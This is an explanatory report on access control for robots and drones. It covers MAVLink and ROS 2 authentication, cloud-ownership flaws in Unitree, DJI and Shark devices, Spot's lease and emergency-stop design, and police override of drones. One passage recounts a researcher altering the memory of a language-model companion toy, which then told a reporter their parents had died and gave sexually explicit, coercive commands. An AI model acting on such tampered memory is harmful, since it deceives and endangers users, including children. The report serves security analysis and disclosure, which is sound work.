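A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key signatures in common use today. It would weaken MAVLink signing much less, because that relies on a hash and a shared key. The best known general quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps to find a random 32-byte key. This threat matters when an operator wants public-key signatures, for instance to prove later which person gave an order.

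In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a developer presents the ArduPilot community with a scheme that uses ML-DSA-87, a quantum-resistant signature method. One signature takes 4,627 bytes, while MAVLink's takes six and the entire command in the developer's test took 41. A MAVLink message holds at most 255 bytes of content, so the signature alone needs at least 19 messages. A radio that carries 5,000 bytes a second would take almost a second to send it. The radio is likely to be the bottleneck, because computing the signature took only 509 microseconds, though on a faster processor than most drones carry.

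The extra data also failed to get through a relay. The developer first attached the signature to the end of the command and sent both through MAVProxy, a program that forwards messages between ground stations and drones. MAVProxy rebuilt the command from the parts it recognised and discarded the rest without a warning, so 4,668 bytes went in and 41 came out. The drone would then have rejected a genuine command or, if it didn't require a signature, obeyed without any proof of who sent it. The developer now proposes splitting the signature across separate messages, which relays should forward intact.

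One participant objected that adding four kilobytes to every message was untenable. The developer answered that only critical commands, such as arming the drone or changing its route, would carry the long signature. Everything else would carry a 40-byte code made with a shared key. The critic called this a half measure, then conceded that the criticism was probably too dismissive and suggested protecting the whole session instead. Another participant argued that operators can exchange keys over USB before a flight, so a short code is enough as long as a quantum computer can't work out the key.

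The USB argument is convincing for the plant's single drone. The long signature is worth considering where several people command one machine and someone may later have to prove who gave an order. A shared-key code can't prove this, since anyone with the key could have produced it.

Ordinary public-key signatures are a compromise if quantum computers are not yet a concern. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, checking one took between 27 and 188 microseconds, depending on the method. This is at least 19 times as long as the kind of check MAVLink uses, but still well under a millisecond. The fastest method, Ed25519, produces a 64-byte signature, too long for MAVLink's six-byte field. Lee and colleagues recommend Ed25519 for critical messages, such as those distributing keys, and a fast shared-key check for routine traffic.

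### Certificates in ROS 2

ROS 2 is an open-source framework for connecting the programs in a robot, and sometimes in several robots. One program publishes messages, such as camera images or wheel speeds, on a named topic, and other programs subscribe to that topic. With the default settings, any program that can reach the robot's ROS 2 network can publish a wheel speed. Some drones that use MAVLink also have this problem, because PX4 can take flight commands from ROS 2 through a separate bridge that MAVLink signing doesn't cover.

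SROS2, the set of security tools for ROS 2, relies on the DDS Security standard. DDS (Data Distribution Service) is the messaging system that most ROS 2 robots use. Suppose the steel plant builds its own wheeled robot, with a navigation program that drives the wheels and a camera program that should only send pictures.

The plant first creates a certificate authority. It keeps the authority's private key somewhere safe and copies the public certificate to every machine. It then issues each program a private key and a certificate that contains the program's identity. Programs can also share an identity, which saves work, but they then also share permissions.

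Next, the plant writes a permissions file for each identity. The file lists which topics the identity may publish to, which it may subscribe to, and the dates between which the permissions apply. For example, the navigation program may publish wheel speeds, but the camera program may not. The authority signs the file, so a program can't extend its own permissions by editing it. A second signed file, the governance file, sets rules for the whole network, such as which messages to encrypt and whether to admit programs without certificates.

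When two programs connect, each sends the other its certificate and permissions file. Each also signs data that includes a fresh random value from the other, which proves that it holds the private key that matches its certificate and isn't replaying an earlier exchange. Both programs check the documents they receive against the authority's certificate. They then use Diffie–Hellman to agree on a temporary secret without sending it over the network, and use that secret to exchange keys for their messages. A fast shared-key method encrypts the messages and detects any changes to them.

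If the camera program tries to publish a wheel speed, the navigation and motor programs reject the message because the camera program's permissions don't include that topic. ROS 2 can therefore check authorisation as well as authentication, whereas a MAVLink key lets its holder send any command.

This design also avoids much of the overhead that worried members of the ArduPilot forum. The programs perform the slow public-key operations when they connect, then switch to fast shared keys. As with any shared key, the messages then carry no lasting proof of who sent them.

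SROS2 has a strict mode, in which a program refuses to start if its security files are missing, and a permissive mode, in which it starts anyway, without protection. Permissive mode is the default, so a developer who turns security on but forgets to choose strict mode can end up running unprotected programs.

### What researchers found in 2022, and what has changed

Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, tested whether SROS2 provided its intended protection. They wrote a formal model of how ROS 2 programs connect and communicate, then found four vulnerabilities using a model checker, a tool that searches the states a model can reach for any that break a stated security rule. They confirmed in simulation and on physical groups of robots that an attacker could use these vulnerabilities to obtain unauthorised permissions or steal sensitive information. Open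 Robotics, which then led ROS development, acknowledged the findings.

Permissions are hard to withdraw because a signed permissions file remains valid until its end date. If the plant narrows a robot's permissions, the robot can keep presenting the old file unless the other machines have some way to check whether the plant has withdrawn it. Expiry doesn't help much, since the SROS2 tools have issued certificates that last ten years.

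The handshake between programs can also reveal their permissions, because the two sides exchange the permission files before they share a secret for encrypting them. White, Caiazza and colleagues showed in *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (2019) that an eavesdropper could use this information to map a robot's software and pick out targets. Deng and colleagues later proposed encrypting the files so that only the intended recipients can read them.

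The 2022 results describe the software of that time, and operators now have more options. Current versions of ROS 2 can load a revocation list, which names certificates that the authority has canceled before their expiry dates. The plant still has to get the list to every robot, and the list cancels identities but not outdated permissions files. Version 1.2 of the DDS Security standard adds an optional pre-shared key that can encrypt even the first messages between programs. Outsiders then can't read the permissions unless they extract that key from a robot.

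Developers can also replace DDS with Zenoh, a messaging system that ROS 2 has fully supported since 2025 and that has its own encryption and access rules. Zenoh needs a separate analysis before anyone can call it safer, because Deng and colleagues' model doesn't cover it. None of these options protects a robot until somebody installs and configures the newer software, and a robot shipped in 2022 may have none of them.

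### What one captured robot gives away

Suppose the plant now has ten drones, and a thief steals one and reads the MAVLink key from its memory card. If all ten use the same key, the thief can command the other nine. According to PX4's documentation, a valid signature shows that a message came from a device with the key, but not which device, and any holder can sign as any sender. On a single drone, the ground station, the onboard computer and even a camera may all hold the key, in which case the camera can sign flight commands as the operator.

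If each drone has its own key, the theft of one drone compromises only that drone. MAVLink permits this, but the plant then has to manage ten keys, and its ground station must use the right one for each connection. PX4 has no automatic way to change keys, so if the drones share a key and one is stolen, somebody has to land the other nine and install a new key on each.

Someone who steals a ROS 2 robot gets its private key, certificate and permissions. The thief can pose as that robot and do whatever its permissions allow, but can't create new identities or extend the permissions without the certificate authority's private key. That limit holds only if the plant kept the authority's key off the robot. The SROS2 tools create the authority's key and the robots' files in one folder, and a developer in a hurry could copy the whole folder to every machine. Anyone who captured one of those robots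 could then create identities and extend permissions, which would be worse than the theft of a MAVLink key.

Broad permissions weaken the protection too. If the plant let every robot publish on every topic to save time during testing, a thief with one robot's identity could send wheel speeds to all of them. Even a robot with permission only to listen may hold the shared key for its topic, and could use it to forge messages to the other listeners. DDS Security has an optional check against this. The sender adds a separate code for each receiver, which makes messages larger and requires more processing.

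A random MAVLink key installed over a cable is a sensible choice for one drone and one ground station, preferably with the link itself encrypted too. Certificates are worth the extra work once a plant has several robots that need different permissions, as long as someone keeps those permissions narrow and can revoke a stolen robot's certificate on all the other robots.

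## Pairing, ownership and cloud accounts

An engineer can install a drone's signing key over a cable, but most people who buy a robot never see a key. They install an app, hold a phone near the robot and log in, and a few minutes later the robot accepts their commands. During setup, the app, the robot and the maker's servers bind the robot to the owner's account. The servers then have to enforce that binding.

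In 2025 and 2026, researchers found missing checks at nearly every stage of this process, in products from Unitree, DJI, SharkNinja and Energize Lab. They seldom had to break any encryption, and in several cases their own valid account, token or certificate also worked on other people's robots.

### A key for each robot

The manufacturer assigns each robot a serial number in the factory and should also give it a unique secret key, ideally stored in a chip that can use the key without revealing it. The serial number alone can't prove a robot's identity, because anyone can copy it from the box or a photo in a resale listing.

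IEEE Spectrum reports that in 2025 Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids all protected their Bluetooth setup connection with the same built-in keys. Makris, who found the flaw with Kevin Finisterre, published the keys that July. Anyone in Bluetooth range could then pass as an authenticated user. The robots also didn't check whether the Wi-Fi details they received contained anything else, so an attacker could add a command and the robot would run it with full privileges. One mistake affected so many models because they share firmware, according to the official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

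Fixing the flaw required new software on every robot. The researchers first wrote to Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree stated that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) also found fixed keys in the encryption of the G1's configuration, which suggests a repeated practice. IEEE Spectrum quotes him advising owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated network.

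Yarbo (2026), a maker of yard robots, admitted to a similar mistake after Makris published a report on its machines that May. The company reset the administrator passwords that its robots had shared and disabled its remote diagnostic connections. It also promised to give each robot its own credentials and to require the owner's permission before its staff connect.

### Proof that the buyer has the robot

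A new robot isn't on any network, so the owner's phone usually connects to it over Bluetooth or a temporary Wi-Fi network that the robot creates, and sends it the name and password of the local Wi-Fi. The robot has no registered owner yet to check the person's identity against, but it can check that they have physical access to it, for example by requiring them to press a button or enter a code printed under the battery.

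Being within Bluetooth range is much weaker evidence, because a neighbour or someone in the car park may be in range too. *CVE-2026-78306*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes DJI drones that let anyone in Bluetooth range change the drones' Wi-Fi settings without authentication.

By 2026 the Unitree G1 used a more elaborate scheme in which each robot had its own key. The robot sent this key to the phone in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The app sent the encrypted key to the cloud, received the decrypted key and could then change the robot's settings. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme defeated this scheme. The robot gave its encrypted key to any device that requested it, without Bluetooth pairing. This would have been tolerable if the cloud had checked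 who owned the robot, but it decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account.

With the key, Laflamme could reach the protected setup functions, where a programming error gave him full control of the computer that moves the robot.

Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him at least $5,000. The check did not revoke keys the service had already issued. According to The Hacker News, an attacker now needs either an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Owners therefore still need a firmware fix for the other flaws, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates 7.7 out of 10. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released firmware on 1 September that should block the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it.

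### One account, one robot

Once the robot is online, the app asks the maker's server to register it to the owner's account. The server should require evidence that this person is setting up this robot now, such as a short-lived code that the robot has just given to the phone. After that, commands usually travel from the phone through the server to the robot, so the app still works when the owner is out. The robot obeys commands because they come from its maker's server, and in the usual design it can't check whether the server verified who sent them.

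DJI's servers treated Sammy Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums when he had only wanted to drive his own, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes how he used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), the server sorted messages into topics, much as ROS 2 does, but did not limit which topics a logged-in device could read. DJI encrypted the connection, which stopped eavesdroppers but did not restrict anyone the server had let in.

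Gonzague Dambricourt, who tried a limited version of Azdoufal's app, told The Verge that he could watch his own Romo's camera feed before he had paired the vacuum. It was apparently sending video through DJI's servers before it had a registered owner.

About half an hour after DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of devices still sending him data. The company later said that its first patch, on 8 February, had missed some servers and that a second, on 10 February, completed the fix.

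A check also has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control. In 2024, hackers used Ecovacs vacuums to shout slurs. Malwarebytes notes that only the phone app checked the vacuums' PIN, so anyone who sent commands with different software could ignore it.

SharkNinja made the same mistake as DJI, but with certificates. Its Shark vacuums used them to connect to Amazon's cloud, but the company never restricted a certificate to the vacuum that carried it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted a certificate from a vacuum he had bought and could use it to command others in the same Amazon region. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Rogerson (2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State, who calls this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".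 The certificate correctly identified a Shark vacuum, but the server also let anyone holding it command other vacuums.

tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja promised a completion date by 10 July, missed that deadline and fixed the flaw on 20 July. Owners had waited 141 days for a change to the company's own servers.

Ownership checks also have to cover a robot's settings. Energize Lab makes Eiliko, a talking companion toy that runs on a language model. TechSpot reports that Azdoufal altered the memory of a unit a reporter had bought and changed how its model responded. The toy then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the toy advised against getting into a stranger's car. But the service had let someone who did not own the toy change what it said.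 More than 31,000 of the user profiles in the exposed data belonged to children. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings.

### Selling the robot

When a steel plant sells an inspection robot, the maker's server must delete the old binding and reject the plant's tokens, and the robot must erase its stored accounts, Wi-Fi passwords and maps. If a factory reset clears the robot but leaves the old binding on the server, the plant might still be able to watch the new owner through the cameras. If the server deletes the binding but the robot still accepts an old local key, a former employee who has that key could connect to the robot from nearby.

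None of the five cases involved a resold robot, but two suggest how a seller could retain access after a sale. The G1's key could remain useful to anyone who already had it, including a previous owner who had obtained it legitimately. A Shark certificate identified the vacuum, not its owner, and a seller could have kept a copy. A reset should therefore replace any secret that the old owner could have extracted.

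Resetting a robot shouldn't be so easy that a thief can claim it by holding down a button. Makers can require the old owner to release the robot from their account first, but then a buyer who can't reach the seller can't set it up. The maker therefore needs a way to reassign the robot on proof of purchase, which a thief could also use by fooling the maker's support staff.

### How much the researchers showed

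The headline figures in these cases mix robots that someone controlled with robots that someone could probably have controlled.

| Case | Demonstrated | Inferred or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree, 2025 | Published attack code that restarts a robot | Lasting control of all four models; automatic spread |
| Unitree G1, 2026 | Full control; spread tested on two robots in one room | Spread through a site with many robots |
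| DJI Romo, 2026 | Data from 6,700 devices in 24 countries; the floor plan from one reviewer's vacuum; live video from Azdoufal's own | Driving and watching through about 7,000 vacuums |
| Shark, 2026 | Control of one of tokay0's vacuums with a certificate from another | Control of hundreds of thousands in one region |
| Energize Lab, 2026 | Access to 13 million conversations; changed behaviour on one reporter's robot | The same change to all 68,000 at once |

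Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in nine minutes while a reporter watched. By then DJI had blocked access to other people's cameras and controls, so the reporter did not see him drive a stranger's vacuum. He says he had tested that earlier with a friend. DJI acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video, and said that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions".

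tokay0 watched one Amazon region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, of which 673,816 (44%) replied to a command probe. He took control of none of those machines except his own. Still, generalising from two vacuums is safer here than it would be with a mechanical fault, because the missing limit was in the cloud's permissions and not in the individual vacuums. The second figure is a reasonable estimate of how many were exposed in that region. It is no evidence that anyone broke into them, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports no public sign that criminals used the flaw.

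Makris and Finisterre argued in 2025 that a compromised Unitree robot could scan for others over Bluetooth and take them over without human help. That is plausible, since every robot accepted the same keys, but the attack they published only restarted a robot. In 2026, Laflamme tested the spread between two G1s. His method relied on Unitree's cloud to decrypt the next robot's key, so the ownership check Unitree added also blocked the spread. The check would not have stopped the 2025 version, because an infected robot would already have had the keys it needed.

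Even a working infection dies out unless each infected robot reaches, on average, at least one more vulnerable robot. It would stop in a household with one humanoid but could spread through a laboratory with thirty, and a robot that walks or travels in a van could carry it to another building. For a cloud flaw like Shark's, spread between robots hardly matters, because the attacker can reach every vacuum in the region from one place.

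### Setting up the plant's robot

A sound sequence for the steel plant's inspection robot would look something like this:

1. Compare the serial number with the order, and have the tablet verify the robot's certificate before anyone types a password.
2. Connect by cable, or over the robot's own Wi-Fi in a closed-off area, and replace any factory passwords before the robot joins another network.
3. Install the current firmware.
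4. Create an administrator account that belongs to the plant and not to one engineer, make sure a second person can recover it, and give the engineer an ordinary user account.
5. Decide whether the robot needs the maker's cloud at all. If it does, register the robot, then try to find and command it from an unrelated test account.
6. Turn off Bluetooth and any setup mode that stays open, and confirm that a second phone can't start the setup again.
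7. Remove a test user and check that both the login and any token already issued to it stop working. Write down how to release the robot when the plant sells it.

The plant is most likely to skip the test from an unrelated account, even though it is the one that checks for the kind of flaw found in the G1's cloud service. Because the plant can't see the rules on the maker's servers and shouldn't probe other customers' robots, it should also ask the maker whether an independent tester has tried to use one customer's account to get into another's.

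Step 7 matters on Spot because its tokens last twelve hours. An engineer who loses access at noon might still hold a token from that morning, and the plant should find out before that happens whether the robot would still accept it.

### What EU law requires

Three sets of EU product rules now bear on these checks, although two of them are not yet fully in force.

| Rules | Apply from | Access control | Repair |
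|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive | 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected radio devices must not harm networks, and must protect personal data | The supporting standard, EN 18031, covers secure updates; the rules set no minimum support period |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Connecting another device must not create a hazard; control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one | Machines must log changes to safety software; the regulation sets no minimum period for security updates |
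| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Products must have secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access | Makers must handle flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years |

The Romo shows the limits of certification under the first set of rules. DJI notes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that the vacuum is certified to EN 18031 and to ETSI EN 303 645, a general standard for connected consumer products. DJI's *Security Audits & Certifications* dates the ETSI certificate to 2025, before anyone reported the flaw. Both certificates may have been accurate, since the radio rules cover the device and the missing check was on a server.

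The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by treating the maker's remote data processing as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions. A server that relays commands to a vacuum should therefore count. The Act also requires makers to let users reset a product and permanently remove their data, which would help with resale.

Most of these duties cover older products, such as the plant's current robot, only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. The reporting duty covers them even without modification. Since September, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw. A researcher's private report of a flaw doesn't trigger this duty, so SharkNinja's 141 days would not have broken it.

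The Machinery Regulation mainly aims to prevent injuries, so a maker could comply with it and still leak customers' floor plans, as long as the leak couldn't make the machine dangerous. It largely excludes household appliances, so it will matter much less for robot vacuums than for walking robots and humanoids.

The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Malwarebytes doubts that regulators could easily collect them from a company in Shenzhen that ignores their letters. That is a fair concern, but the Act also puts duties on importers and distributors within the EU, whom regulators can pursue more easily.

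### Who should keep the record of ownership

A maker can keep the binding between robot and owner in its cloud, or the robot can store it locally and accept commands only from the owner's devices. Flaws are quicker to fix in the cloud. Unitree's server check protected robots even if their owners did nothing, while the firmware fix came later and has to reach each robot. A server can also quickly cut off a stolen account's access to every robot at once.

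But a single mistake on the server can expose every customer, as it did at DJI. A central fix can also be incomplete without the maker noticing, and the maker's own employees may have access. Finisterre told The Verge that storing Romo data in the United States does not stop DJI staff in China from reading it. If the maker closes, or stops answering as Energize Lab did, a robot that takes orders only through the maker's servers may become useless or stay vulnerable.

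With local binding, an attacker generally has to approach each robot or get onto its network, and the robot keeps working if the maker's servers fail. But local binding can still be insecure. Unitree's shared keys were a flaw in a local connection, and they were the hardest of the five problems to repair centrally. Keeping robots offline also delays repairs. Yarbo let worried owners do so without losing warranty cover, but they had to reconnect to receive the security update.

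Makers could combine pairing with cloud accounts. At setup, the robot would store the public key of the owner's phone, and the phone would sign each order. The maker's server could still relay orders and suspend a stolen account, but it couldn't forge an order that the robot would accept. A Shark vacuum built this way would have rejected commands sent with another vacuum's certificate. The owner's devices would also have to encrypt and decrypt the video, or a flaw like the Romo's would still expose it. Losing the phone would be a bigger nuisance, and the maker could still bypass these protections with a software update.

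That combination seems best for a household, because few people will maintain a robot's security themselves. The plant has staff who can install updates and a network it controls, so it should keep the binding local and connect to the maker only for updates and service. It then has to check for updates on a schedule, because the maker can't repair a robot that never connects.

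## Sharing, handing over and stopping control

Once the steel plant has bound its inspection robot to its own accounts, the day-shift engineer, a colleague in the control room and the scheduling software all have valid logins. All three are entitled to command the robot, and they may try to send it to different places at the same time. The plant must also be able to stop the robot no matter who is driving it, and the person who needs it stopped may not have a login.

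### One driver at a time

Spot accepts movement commands only from whoever holds the lease. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program can acquire the lease if nobody holds it. The program then sends regular keep-alive signals to retain the lease, and returns it when the job ends so that the next program needn't wait for a timeout. Services that only report information, such as camera images, don't require the lease, so several people can watch while one drives.

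If the keep-alive signals stop for long enough, the lease goes stale, and any other logged-in program may acquire it. If the engineer's tablet loses Wi-Fi behind a furnace and reconnects before another program has acquired the lease, the lease becomes fresh again and the engineer can continue. If the scheduling software has already acquired it, the engineer has to get control back from that software. How the robot behaves while the tablet is disconnected is a separate design decision.

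A program can also take the lease by force from a holder that is still active. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a person who knows what they are taking control from, but the robot can't check whether they do. The company doesn't describe any order of seniority either, so whoever took the lease last has it, and two people could keep taking it from each other. The plant needs its own rule for this, which could require the control room to radio the engineer first, since the engineer may be standing next to the robot and expecting it to stay still.

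### Why [6, 1] outranks [5, 13]

Each lease carries a sequence of whole numbers. The robot's lease service issues the first one, called the root, and raises it every time it creates a new lease. A program that holds the lease can add numbers to the sequence to make sub-leases, which it uses to delegate work to other software.

The robot compares two leases number by number, from left to right, and stops at the first difference. The lease [6, 1] outranks [5, 13] because 6 is higher than 5, just as software version 6.1 comes after 5.13.

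Here is how that rule would apply if the control room took the robot from the engineer:

| Event | Lease | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer drives with the tablet | [5, 13] | Accepted, because 5 is the newest root |
| A control-room program takes the lease by force | [6] | The lease service issues a new root |
| The program tells the navigation software to walk to the pump house | [6, 1] | Accepted |
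| The navigation software tells the command service to move the legs | [6, 1, 1] | Accepted |
| The engineer presses "forward" again | [5, 14] | Refused, because 5 is lower than 6 |

The robot would still refuse the tablet however high the tablet raised its second number, because the tablet needs a new root, which only the lease service can issue. The refusal identifies the current owner, so the tablet can show the engineer who has taken over.

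Before comparing leases, the robot checks that the incoming lease starts with a root the lease service issued and covers the parts of the robot that the command would move. It also checks its epoch, a label that marks which leases the robot can compare with each other.

A forced take also cancels everything the previous holder had delegated. If the engineer's tablet had given the navigation software a sub-lease under root 5, root 6 overrides that sub-lease too. ROS 2 permissions are much harder to withdraw.

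A lease can cover the whole body or only the arm, the gripper or the legs. Boston Dynamics recommends that most programs send the whole-body lease and let the robot determine which parts each command needs. Splitting the robot between two programs prevents them from sending conflicting commands to the same joints, but one program can still disrupt the other's task. For example, the program that holds the legs can walk the robot away while the other is using the arm to turn a valve.

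### What a lease doesn't protect

According to Boston Dynamics, leases on its Spot robot prevent accidental commands from disturbing the current owner's work. The leases aren't secret, and their numbers are easy to guess. Numbers alone didn't protect the surgical robot Raven II from a takeover, but Spot requires a program to log in before the lease service gives it a root number.

A thief with the engineer's token is already logged in and can take the lease by force, just as a colleague could. The lease makes the theft easier to notice, since the engineer's next command fails and the refusal message shows another owner. The plant should treat that name as a clue rather than proof, because Boston Dynamics provides the list of names as a debugging aid. A thief who only wants to watch through the cameras doesn't need the lease and wouldn't disturb it.

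### A stop that works by silence

The software stop, not the lease, determines whether the motors may have power. It turns them off if any registered device requests a stop or fails to check in on time. In Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the plant sends the robot a configuration that sets how many devices must keep checking in and how often. Each device registers and then, with every check-in, either requests no stop, tells the robot to sit down and then cut motor power, or tells it to cut power immediately.

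Each check-in has to answer a new number from the robot, so replaying an old check-in won't reset the timer. The device computes the answer with a fixed public rule that uses no secret, so a correct answer shows that a device is responding now, but not whose device it is. The robot relies on the login for that, and Boston Dynamics doesn't include the stop in its list of services that are open without a login.

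None of the documented steps for setting up the stop involves the lease, so a supervisor could presumably register a tablet and halt the robot while someone else was driving it. It should work this way, because the person who sees the danger is often not the one steering.

Every device on the list can stop the robot, so each extra one adds a way for it to stop by accident. If three tablets each have a 1% chance of losing their connection in a given hour, independently of each other, the robot has about a 3% chance of an unwanted stop. Plant staff who tire of these stops may lengthen the timeout. Spot allows timeouts of up to 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours, for the one device whose messages the robot's firmware verifies. With a timeout that long, the robot could keep walking for hours after the engineer lost the tablet.

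If a program replaces the configuration while the motors are running, the robot loses its record of the registered devices and cuts the power, which makes it fall. A developer could do this by mistake.

Up to version 3.2 of its software, Spot would not power its motors until someone had set up this service. Since version 3.3, the list of devices can be empty and the robot can work without the service. That probably suits robots that patrol out of network range, since a required check-in would halt them whenever they lost coverage. Commands that expire quickly still limit the damage if a program steering the robot crashes, but they help less on a long mission the robot runs by itself. Spot can also have hardware stops, and Boston Dynamics notes that activating any one of them keeps the motors off. A plant where people share the floor with the robot should keep at least one device on the list,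 with a timeout of a few seconds.

### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

The four-legged Vision 60 robot had no effective login and did not reliably limit who could control it. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, published on 27 July 2026, describes three flaws that Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app.

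The most basic flaw is a missing login, which INCIBE rates 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. Although strangers may need to stop a robot, there is no good reason to let them drive it.

A modified app could join a live session unnoticed because the robot accepted several sessions at once without properly checking the apps that opened them. The intruder could then watch the video and partly control the robot. INCIBE rates this flaw 7.7. With a lease like Spot's, the intruder would have had to take the lease from the operator before driving the robot, but the lease would not have revealed an intruder who only watched.

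The flaw that let an attacker lock the operator out, also rated 8.7, exists because the messages have no cryptographic protection. If the operator's emergency stop uses the same connection, the operator presumably loses the emergency stop too. Spot's software stop would behave differently, because the robot halts when a registered device is cut off. An attacker could exploit that to halt the robot at will, but a halted robot is much less dangerous than one the attacker controls.

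Sources disagree about whether a fix exists. INCIBE's advisory reports none, and NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026), which covers the lock-out flaw, lists none either. vuln.today's *Vision 60*, a page on a site that collects security notices, labels all three flaws as patched and mentions a patch from the maker, but doesn't identify it. The disagreement probably started with CVE Program's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the official record of the missing login. Its solution field also lists no reported fix, but its link to INCIBE's advisory is tagged "patch".

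Ghost Robotics may have repaired the app without announcing it, but an owner should assume the flaws are still there until the company names a version that removes them. The robot's history supports this caution, because Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-43059 · Ghost Robotics · Ghost Robotics Vision 60* had no information about a fix for the unauthenticated control channel that INCIBE disclosed in 2025. However, CISA's assessment in the CVE record found no sign of anyone exploiting the missing login.

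### Stop buttons for people without a login

Industrial machines usually have a stop button that anyone can press, because a worker pinned against a railing by a robot can't log in to anything. A trespasser can press it too. Driverless cars in San Francisco had no such button, but according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), activists immobilised cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on the hoods.

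The plant should accept that risk, because a false stop only means a missed gauge reading, while someone could lose a leg if there were no button. It can limit the nuisance by letting anyone stop the robot but requiring a login to restart it, and by alerting the control room whenever somebody presses the button. The choice is harder for a robot that guards a fence, because an intruder may be the person nearest the button. A drone in flight can't have this kind of open stop, because cutting its motors would make it fall.

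An emergency stop that needs no login should also work only for people near the robot. Someone within its reach may be in danger, but someone sending a stop over the internet almost certainly isn't and could halt a whole fleet from another country, so a remote stop needs a login. Wi-Fi is an intermediate case because its range extends beyond the people the robot could hurt. The Vision 60's open emergency stop would have worked for someone in a parked van as well as someone under the robot.

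### When the police want the drone

US law now lets many more officers take a drone away from its operator. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* explains that only a few federal agencies had this power until 18 December 2025, when President Trump signed the act. The act lets state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison authorities disable, seize or destroy drones that pose a credible threat. The FCC, the US communications regulator, notes that the officers need training. The justice and homeland security departments published the detailed rules on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

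The gentlest way to seize a drone in the air is to send it commands over its own radio link and land it. That works only if the drone accepts commands from someone other than its operator, so the police depend on a missing check on who sent the command, an unpatched flaw or help from the maker. A PX4 drone with its default settings will accept commands from anyone with the right equipment, whether a police officer or a thief. Once the operator installs a signing key, neither can command the drone without the key, and the police have to jam it, catch it or shoot it down.

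Strong binding makes it harder for police to take over a drone and land it, which over a full stadium is far safer than letting it fall. Makers should still secure weak links, because a pilot who means harm can turn on signing in a few minutes. Weak links therefore mostly help police against careless pilots, while exposing every lawful drone to criminals.

Legislators could instead require every drone to accept a police credential. Certificates would be better than one secret key shared by all drones, which would repeat Unitree's mistake with its built-in keys. Each drone would store only a public key, and a police certificate could permit a single order, such as "land". Thousands of agencies would have to protect their private keys and report stolen ones quickly. A hostile pilot could also delete the police's public key, since anyone can change PX4's open-source code.

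### Police authority on the freeway

Police have legal authority to direct traffic, but they have no way to prove it to a driverless car. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers slowed and held traffic on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area to clear debris. A driverless Waymo taxi reached the front of the queue and tried to pass the patrol cars. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how officers steered their cruisers into its path until it rejoined the queue. The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident before or afterwards.

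The officers couldn't give the car an order it was bound to accept, so they relied on its collision avoidance. Anyone with a large vehicle could have done the same. The car never received an authenticated command, so it didn't disobey one. A human driver would have understood from the patrol cars and their position that the police wanted everyone to wait.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the company's cars had entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 the day before, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The company told ABC News that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling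 incidents*, 2026).

California already had a law meant to connect officers with driverless cars. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw) took effect on 1 July 2026. Officers deal with the car through its company. A remote human operator must answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an officer directs or let the officer move it. The car must have a voice link to that operator, and if it has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it. Officials can send the company a message closing an area to its cars, which the company must pass to its fleet within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that cars already inside the area must leave.

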